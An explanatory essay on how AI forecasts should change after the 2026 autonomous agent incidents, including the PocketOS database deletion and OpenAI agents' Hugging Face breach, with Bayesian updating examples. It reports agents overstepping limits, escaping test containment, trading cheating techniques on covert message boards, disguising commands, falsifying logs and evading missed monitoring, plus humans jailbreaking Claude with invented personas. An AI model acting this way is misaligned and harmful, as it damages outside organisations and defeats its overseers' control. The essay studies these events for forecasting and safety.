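# How a first serious autonomous agent incident should change AI forecasts and timelines

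## What counts as a first serious agent incident, and what was forecast beforehand

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a human approving each one. An agent incident is serious when the agent's own unauthorised actions harm or compromise people or systems outside its operator's control. The best-known case happened in July 2026. OpenAI models being tested got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

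Forecasters then had to decide which of their numbers to change. Many keep a timeline, a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a given milestone. One milestone is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines as the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

An incident can change a timeline, or a forecast of harm, through three quantities. Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries. Propensity is how often it does a harmful or forbidden thing when it has the chance. Regulatory response is what governments do afterwards, which may or may not slow development. An accident from April 2026 shows why it is a mistake to raise all three estimates together after a frightening event.

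### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, its coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the product used for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another, and the token's permissions were broad enough to reach the live database. The deletion also erased the backups on the volume. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than thirty hours. Rental firms lost access to their bookings and customer records until Railway recovered the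 data.

This incident adds almost nothing to what we know about capability, because a single command did the damage and any program holding that token could have sent it. Notably, the agent ran the command despite a rule against running destructive or irreversible commands without explicit user approval. When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken.

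So the deletion is evidence about propensity, though less clear than the headlines suggested. The account is mostly Crane's, and a model's later explanation of an action may not describe what led to it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a short AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. If that is right, the agent failed partly because it lacked competence, and a more capable model might make the same mistake less often. One deletion also can't establish a rate without a count of the times the same agent met an obstacle and stopped to ask.

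Before the accident, Railway's API carried out deletions immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway then gave the API the same 48-hour window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). A company changing its own product is no reason to expect a new law. A forecaster looking only at PocketOS should have left their forecasts for capability and regulation roughly unchanged and raised their estimate of propensity slightly.

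If testers tell an agent to break into a practice server and it succeeds, they learn about its capability but not its propensity to do such things unasked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has collected cases in which propensity exceeded capability. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 occasions on which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of them with some element of deception as well as overreach. In none did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the logs. Some came close in severity to what a minimal "rogue deployment" (AI running outside its developer's control) would need, but sustaining one against a determined effort to shut it down looked well beyond the capabilities METR had observed.

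### How far the damage travels

The PocketOS incident counts as a serious agent incident under a strict reading of the definition, because the rental firms had no control over the agent and lost access to their records for a day or more. But the main damage was to the operator's own data, and most people who talk about a "first serious incident" mean something larger. Ranking incidents by severity makes this disagreement easier to see.

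| Rung | What an agent does without authorisation | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destroys or exposes data in systems its operator let it use | Yes, many times |
| 2 | Breaks into another organisation's systems | Yes, with models from several developers |
| 3 | Causes death, serious injury or grave disruption of critical infrastructure | No clear case |
| 4 | Causes mass harm, such as 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | No |

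Incidents on the bottom rung had occurred well before July 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case from July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records further deletions a year later by the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

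Kumar and colleagues' registry is the best available check on how common such events were. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidate events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Merging duplicates left 487 records. In 336 of these, a generative AI system itself took the action. The rest included cases where a person acted on the AI's output, the AI was the target of an attack, or the system was not generative. Only 81 of the 336, or 24%, involved realised harm, meaning a real party suffered a real consequence.

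The 24% mostly reflects who publishes, not the chance that an agent incident does harm. Of the 336 records, 242 are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, and only 3 of these involved harm. Another 56 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, 44 of them harmful. In the remaining 38, the agent went wrong without any adversary, and 34 of those caused harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts cannot give failure rates, because no one knows the total number of agent runs. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Still, at least 34 harmful incidents involved no attacker, so a forecaster who treated the Hugging Face breach as the first time an agent had done damage unprompted would have been wrong on the public record.

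The number of agent incidents varies by orders of magnitude depending on the threshold for counting one. Mawson (2026) noted in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that in October 2026 the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database held 30 incidents since 2022, including file deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. A week or so earlier, Marcus (2026) relayed in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them without known harm in the real world. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. A forecast of "the number of agent incidents" is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies the threshold.

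Agents had reached the second rung several times by December. The July intrusion also hit a customer account at Modal Labs, a cloud company, but not its core platform, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run. Anthropic has published a report on breakouts by its own agents.

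Whether the Hugging Face breach came first depends on whether incidents are dated by occurrence or by disclosure. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) recounts an episode that began before the breach but became public after it. OpenAI agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for tips on cheating in their evaluations. The wiki's moderators were already deleting pages in June, but the public learned of the episode only in September. It is also hard to classify, because anyone may edit the wiki and the agents had no need to break in. Forecasters can use the date of occurrence to estimate how often such incidents happen and the date of disclosure to establish when outsiders could have changed their minds.

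Lawmakers have mostly set their thresholds above the second rung. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses. The EU's AI Act reserves "serious incident" for death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, whose wording New York has adopted, generally requires death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The one clause that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

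Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the threshold in American state law. Whether the Hugging Face breach was a "serious incident" as the EU defines it remains disputed, because European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. International rules were even less developed. In April, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs more than a national response.

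As of December 2026, then, no publicly known incident belonged on the third or fourth rung. METR cautions that it relies mostly on what companies publish and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that they did not report or did not catch. That caution applies to every count here.

Definitions of "mass harm" also vary widely. An earlier version of New York's law set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Two forecasters can therefore both give catastrophe a 10% chance while imagining death tolls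 that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

### Forecasts from before the breach

Once an event has happened, people find it hard to recall how likely they had thought it was. In December 2024, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra registered predictions for the end of 2025, and a year later she scored them. Her predictions were somewhat too high for benchmark results and much too low for revenue. She had expected the leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion a year, and the scorers put the figure at $30.5 billion. Her impression was that she had made the opposite errors in earlier years, but nobody can check because she hadn't written down clear predictions.

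A forecast needs a probability and written rules for deciding whether it came true, which forecasters call resolution criteria. Cotra put the chance of "unrecoverable loss of control" in 2026 at 0.5%, and defined it as AI systems operating outside any human's control and robust against even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to stop them. The July breach clearly does not meet that definition. Without it, people could have argued indefinitely about whether the event she forecast had happened.

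The most useful baseline for July 2026 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute designed it as a three-year survey that repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. According to a note appended to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics found an error in how it had framed one question.

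The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The respondents could have read about PocketOS, and some cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, but none could have known of the Hugging Face breach. Their answers are fixed at a known date, unlike a prediction market's price, which keeps moving with the news.

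In one survey question, experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The death threshold seems more likely to be met than the damage threshold, because a single airliner crash can kill 50 people, while $100 billion is nearly five times the $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for all of 2025.

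The panel also gave dates, and here a careless reader can go badly wrong. Experts and superforecasters put a 25% chance on the event coming by 2031 and 50% by 2035, but these are conditional forecasts: each is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another occurs, in this case that the event happens by 2050 at all. To get the plain probability one multiplies:

- experts, by 2031: 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%
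- experts, by 2035: 0.62 × 0.50 = 31%
- superforecasters, by 2031: 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5%
- superforecasters, by 2035: 0.70 × 0.50 = 35%

This is approximate, because the product of two medians may differ from the median of the individual products. Spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2031, the experts' 15.5% implies that, just before the breach, they saw about a 3% chance per year of a fourth-rung event.

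The 62% forecast covers more than agents. Respondents most often expected such an event to arise from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or people deliberately weaponising AI. Several of these could happen without an agent exceeding its authority, so the chance of mass harm from an agent's own unauthorised actions must be lower than 62%, but the published figures do not show by how much. They also do not include a forecast for the second rung, an agent breaking into another organisation. The event that occurred therefore could not prove the panel right or wrong, and could only be evidence about a higher rung.

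The panel's experts gave far lower probabilities for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at 1% by 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Some respondents gave lower figures because they expected warning events to bring protective rules first. Forecasters often call these events warning shots, meaning incidents that persuade decision-makers that a larger danger is real. Anyone who now lowers one of those forecasts because governments have had their warning risks counting the same consideration twice.

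The panel's experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected a restriction early pointed to the Mythos decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and to enforcement powers that the EU would gain in August 2026. Those who expected it late thought that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of state action, and that governments usually regulate how a product is used rather than its release.

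The resolution criteria for this question had their first test within two days. On 12 June the US government ordered a halt to all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the order did not count, because the question concerned initial release and Anthropic had already released both models.

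## What happened in the 2026 incidents, and when it became known

The Hugging Face breach ran from 9 to 13 July 2026, and details became public in stages between Hugging Face's first notice on 16 July and two investigation reports on 26 August. Over those six weeks, the apparent culprit changed from an unknown hacker to an AI system under test, and then from one agent to about 700. Anyone who revised a forecast during that time relied on an account that would soon change.

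### July: an unknown attacker, then a test gone wrong

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had run from start to finish. The agent got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, and took credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face reconstructed this from more than 17,000 logged events. It found no tampering with public models or datasets, and it did not know which AI model the agent had used.

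A forecaster could already learn something about capability from this, but nothing about propensity. Hugging Face guessed that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses implied that a human attacker chose the target. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the event as a sign that hacking was moving from AI-assisted to AI-led. A sensible reader that day would have concluded that criminals or spies had better tools.

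The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their refusals to measure their full ability. The models went to Hugging Face for material that would help them cheat on the test. No one had told them to attack another company. A forecaster who had raised their estimate of deliberate misuse on 16 July now had to reverse most of that increase, though a criminal could use the same capability.

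Several impressions from that week turned out to be wrong, including that only one agent was involved. Most news reports described a single agent, as did *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) and *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and the second sounded close to launch. On 28 July, OpenAI explained that this model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. Anyone who had brought forward their forecast for the public release of such a model should have moved it back.

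On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline of about 17,600 recovered actions taken between 9 and 13 July, with roughly two and a half days spent inside its infrastructure. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) noted that most of the actions failed. Forlini also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI staff first saw signs of an escape on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI's first statement had credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, which made its monitoring sound better than it was.

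Some corrections made the incident look milder. Early news reports counted Modal Labs as a second hacked company, until Hugging Face clarified that the agents had only used a customer's poorly secured application there.

### August: two months of warnings and hundreds of agents

On 5 August two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, traced the behaviour back to May in a talk at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks had discovered that they could write files to an internal service meant for fetching software. They began using it as a message board to trade techniques and access, and in early July the traffic crashed the service. OpenAI cleared the messages, fixed the flaw the agents had been exploiting and believed it had solved the problem,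 but two days later the agents had built another board by a different method.

The talk also revealed how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker. Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence from the video in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After the notice of 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July it wrote again to ask Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

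Some details were misreported even though the talk was on video. OpenAI had launched the agents separately and meant to keep them apart, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* that the model had created multiple copies of itself. Forlini also reported that the agents went to Hugging Face after breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure and not finding what they needed, but their deepest intrusion into OpenAI's own systems came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

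In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that two models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal research model, and that the research model carried out most of it. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. The damage was greater than the notice of 16 July had suggested. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to the internal service on 20 April, almost three months before the attack.

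OpenAI also described the warnings it had missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff let the run continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

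These missed warnings may matter as much to forecasters as the agents' skill, because an incident's damage depends partly on how soon someone stops it. The breach seemed like a sudden escape in July, but by the end of August it looked like the result of about seven weeks in which OpenAI had evidence of the behaviour and did not stop it. Even on 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the decisive alert and the first steps to stop the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

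METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It is based on six days of work at OpenAI and an analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments. Roughly 1,200 used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

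The agents also organised themselves. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest. The investigators concluded that most of the attacking agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers, which they could already generate. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged that Platformer had since the first reports repeated the explanation that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

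Cotra, whose scored predictions appear in the previous section, was one of the three investigators. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had badly wrong when she began investigating, a week before the Black Hat talk. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had spawned several helpers. She had suspected that the reports of agents "leaving notes" were garbled. She was also wrong about the agents' goal, their willingness to make sacrifices for one another, and their efforts to falsify their own logs. Cotra follows this subject for a living and had access to everything public at the end of July, so an ordinary forecaster had little chance of doing better.

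The August reports also have limits. Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. They did not check OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from theirs. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and described those agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised a command it was running. The examples they found were small tests, but successful disguises would be harder to find.

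### Earlier incidents with a human in charge

Hugging Face first guessed that a human attacker had used an AI tool, which fitted the precedents. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government agencies. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state and puts Claude's share of the operation at 80 to 90%. Some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Human operators still ran the campaign. According to MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking methods, they broke the attacks into separate tasks and used invented personas to get past Claude's safeguards.

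The JadePuffer ransomware became public on 1 July, two weeks before the Hugging Face notice, when Clark (2026) published the discovery for the security company Sysdig in *JADEPUFFER*. ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026) called it potentially the first ransomware attack in which a language model automated every stage, from breaking in to encrypting and destroying data. By 6 July, *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) had qualified that description. It reported the view of Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, that a human still directed the model and was not skilled, since the attack stored no decryption keys and gave no bitcoin address for a ransom.

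Both cases are evidence of what attackers can now delegate to agents, but neither is a serious agent incident in the sense used here, because the agents did roughly what their operators wanted.

Only one of the well-known precedents involved an agent going further than its instructions. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, Anthropic described a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had requested. It did not reach its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) or Anthropic's internal systems. Because the model had been told to escape, the escape showed its capability, and only the posting was evidence of its propensity to exceed instructions.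 Headlines about an AI "escaping" tended to merge the two.

### Incidents disclosed after the breach

OpenAI's admission prompted other companies to search their records. Anthropic says it began reviewing its transcripts two days later, on 23 July, and had identified three incidents by the following day. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, one accessed a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

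In these incidents, unlike OpenAI's, the models did not have to defeat any containment before attacking real systems. Anthropic had set them a hacking exercise in a fictional scenario, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest incidents to April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the attacks.

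Meta also said that its models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The German wiki episode became public in September. The Australian government learned that same month of the Medicare breach, which had happened in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Some of those 19 may also appear in other rows of the table below, so adding up the rows could count them twice.

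| Incident | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Degree of autonomy | Harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | September 2025 | November 2025 | Humans directed it; AI did 80–90% of the work | About 30 organisations targeted, some breached | Paul, Weiss; The Hacker News |
| Mythos Preview test escape | Before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Escape requested, public posting not | Details of the method left on public websites | Anthropic |
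| Anthropic's three cases | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Assigned hacking exercise reached real systems | Database accessed; malicious package on 15 systems; about 9,000 targets scanned | Axios; CRN |
| German wiki forum | By June 2026 | September 2026 | Agents acted unasked | Unwanted pages for moderators to delete | Nolan |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026, to the government | Agent acted without authorisation | Portal breached; direct effects minor, according to the prime minister | Information Age |
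| JadePuffer | By 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Human directed it; AI carried out the stages | Data encrypted and destroyed | Scholes; ThaiCERT |
| Hugging Face breach | 9–13 July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | No human directed the attack | Code run on 41 servers; credentials and four private repositories taken | OpenAI |
| Meta's case | Before late August 2026 | By 26 August 2026 | Models under test | Real-world systems hacked | Axios |
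| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May–June 2026 | By 16 October 2026 | Agents misbehaved; varies by case | Varies by case | Fortune |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly three days after the attack ended. Disclosure took much longer when the victim noticed nothing, about three months for the Medicare portal and at least three months for the earliest of Anthropic's incidents. On 15 July 2026, none of the publicly known cases in the table involved an agent breaking into another organisation without a human attacker behind it, although at least three such break-ins had already happened: at least one of Anthropic's incidents and the break-ins at the Medicare portal and Hugging Face.

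This delay distorts any trend drawn from news reports. When sorted by disclosure date, the break-ins seem to begin in mid-July and multiply through the autumn, but many of them happened between April and July. The autumn cluster partly reflects companies searching old logs, so a forecaster who read it as a sudden acceleration in break-ins would be misled. The delay also means that counts for the most recent three months or so are probably too low. The three-month figure rests on a handful of cases, but it is a reason to doubt that September to November 2026 was as quiet as the counts so far suggest.

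### Updating before the investigation is finished

The practical rule is to make a provisional update when the news breaks and revise it when the investigation comes out. For the Hugging Face breach, the gap was 41 days, from 16 July to 26 August. Hugging Face's initial account of what happened on its own servers needed additions but few corrections. However, the early beliefs about who was behind the attack, how many agents took part, what they were after and whether anyone could have stopped them nearly all changed. A first update can therefore rely fairly heavily on what the victim saw in its own logs, and much less on anyone's explanation of it.

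Revising means replacing the provisional update, but it is easy to add to it instead. Suppose a forecaster raised their estimate of propensity on 21 July because agents had broken out of a test, again on 5 August because of the message board, and again on 26 August because there were 700 attackers. They would have counted one event three times. It is safer to go back to the estimate from before 16 July and ask how far everything now known about the event should move it. The forecaster can only do this if they wrote down the old estimate and the facts behind each change.

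These few cases don't establish that early reports consistently understate how bad an incident is. Most of the corrections to the Hugging Face story made it more alarming, but JadePuffer turned out to be less autonomous than first described, and Modal's infrastructure turned out to be intact. If early reports did err consistently in one direction, a forecaster should allow for that at once instead of waiting for corrections.

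Waiting for the full investigation before updating would avoid some of these errors, but it would leave forecasters with a forecast they know is out of date, for weeks or indefinitely. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal obligation to publish in such detail. Other companies may choose not to. For some incidents, the provisional update will be the only one forecasters can make.

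## How far one event should move a probability

After returning to the estimate they held before an incident, a forecaster still has to decide how far to move it. Bayes' rule gives the answer and is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67.

Let H be a hypothesis, for example that the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028. Let E be the evidence, here a serious agent incident during 2026. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Then:

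new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If the incident is twice as likely when timelines are short, the odds double from 0.67 to 1.33. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, 1.33/2.33 = 57%.

The formula has no term for how frightening the event was, so a terrifying incident that was equally likely whether or not H is true leaves the forecast unchanged. People usually find P(E | H) easy to estimate, because they expect agents to break into things if AI is moving fast. They tend to forget P(E | not H), the probability of the same incident if the Automated Coder were still ten years away, even though companies could be careless and agents could hack in that world too.

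### Evidence already in the forecast

A ratio of 2 might suit someone who knew nothing about how well agents could hack, but few forecasters were in that position by July 2026. Anthropic had described the Mythos Preview escape in April. According to thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, published as the attack was starting, included a case of the model using credentials without its user's authorisation. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the breach followed from two "priced-in facts": models had been cheating on benchmarks for years, and they had recently matched or passed the best human hackers.

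An incident should move a forecast less if earlier evidence already led forecasters to expect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before anyone had published strong hacking scores, a forecaster would have given the incident a 40% chance if timelines were short and 20% if they were long, a ratio of 2. The scores make the incident more likely under both hypotheses, because the models that earned them exist whether or not the Automated Coder is near. The chances might now be 60% and 50%, a ratio of 1.2. If the forecaster gave short timelines a 40% probability before the incident, the odds rise from 0.67 to 0.80 and the probability rises only to 44%.

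The difference between 57% and 44% comes from double counting. The forecaster's 40% already took the benchmark scores into account. If it was 30% before them, the scores multiplied the odds by about 1.56, and the scores and the incident together should multiply them by 1.56 × 1.2, or about 1.87. Someone who multiplies by 1.56 for the scores and by 2 for the incident counts the agents' hacking skill twice, once when the scores came out and again when an agent used it. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley's summary of the correct procedure, "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior", which means that the belief after one piece of evidence (the posterior) becomes the starting belief (the prior) for the next.

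Forecasters who update on other people's alarm may count the same evidence twice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the hack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. A forecaster who has already counted the breach should update on Altman's reaction only to the extent that it reveals something the public didn't know. Worried commentators who all read the same disclosure add very little evidence, even if there are a hundred of them.

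The computer scientist Cal Newport reached a ratio near 1 for a different reason. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, he argues that systems built for ExploitGym were meant to get around internet restrictions and break into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Alexander thought the breach showed what worried people already knew, while Newport thought it showed nothing surprising about the models, so both could leave their timelines unchanged. They would still disagree about propensity, where Newport's position is weaker because the models looked for another method despite the benchmark's instructions to use the intended one.

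### Why updates have to balance

A forecaster can check the size of an update before anything happens, because today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Mathematicians call it the law of total expectation (LessWrong, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*).

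Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of short timelines and a 50% chance of a serious incident this year. If an incident would raise the timelines forecast to 36%, a year without one should lower it to 24%, because the two outcomes are equally likely and the forecasts after them must average 30%. A forecaster who wouldn't go down to 24% after a quiet year shouldn't go up to 36% after an incident.

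The two moves are equal here only because the forecaster gave the incident a 50% chance. If they had given it a 10% chance, the same rise to 36% would require their forecast to fall only to 29.3% after a year without an incident. If they had given it an 80% chance, the forecast would have to fall to 6%. Hardly anyone would accept a fall to 6%, and a forecaster who wouldn't should conclude that 36% was too high for an event they thought so likely.

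Forecasters usually forget to lower their probability when no incident occurs, because quiet months don't make headlines. In the coin-flip case, the probability should fall from 30% to 24% gradually, by about half a point per quiet month. Someone who stays at 30% through eleven quiet months and then jumps when an incident occurs has ignored the evidence from those months. If they treat all AI news this way, their forecast will only ever move in one direction.

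Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the error with Friedrich Spee, a confessor to accused witches. Spee saw that whatever an accused woman did was taken as proof of guilt. If she fled, she was guilty, and if she stayed, the devil had kept her there. Forecasters would make the same error if they treated a break-in as proof that agents are dangerous and a quiet year as proof that agents have learned to hide. Agents might hide what they do, since some of those in the breach disguised their commands, but that possibility can only make a quiet year weaker evidence of safety. If an incident would have raised the estimate of danger, the absence of one can't also raise it.

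Two years before the breach, Alexander worked through an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*. Someone is evenly split between two theories of laboratory leaks. The first puts the chance of a leak causing a pandemic at 33% per decade and the second puts it at 10%, for an average of about 21%. Proof that COVID came from a laboratory would shift the split to 76–24 toward the first theory and raise the overall chance to 27.5%. A decade without a leak would instead lower it to 20%. The rise is much larger than the fall because the leak was the less likely outcome. Alexander concluded that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too.

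### Estimating a rate from one event

Often the question is how many more incidents to expect, so the forecaster needs a rate as well as a probability. Suppose incidents of a given severity arrive at random, at an average of λ (lambda) per year. Nobody knows λ. A convenient way to express that uncertainty is a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers, because updating it takes nothing harder than addition. It has two settings:

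- a, the shape, is roughly how many incidents' worth of evidence the estimate rests on
- b is the number of years that evidence is worth

The expected rate is a/b. After n more incidents in t more years, it becomes (a + n)/(b + t). When the first incident happens, n goes from 0 to 1 while t stays the same, so the expected rate is multiplied by (a + 1)/a. A forecaster with a = 1 doubles it, and one with a = 4 raises it by a quarter.

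The table follows two such forecasters, who both start out expecting one incident every two years.

| | a = 1, b = 2 | a = 4, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents per year at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one year without an incident | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| If a first incident then happens | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Chance of at least one incident in the following year, without and with that first incident | 25%, then 44% | 34%, then 41% |

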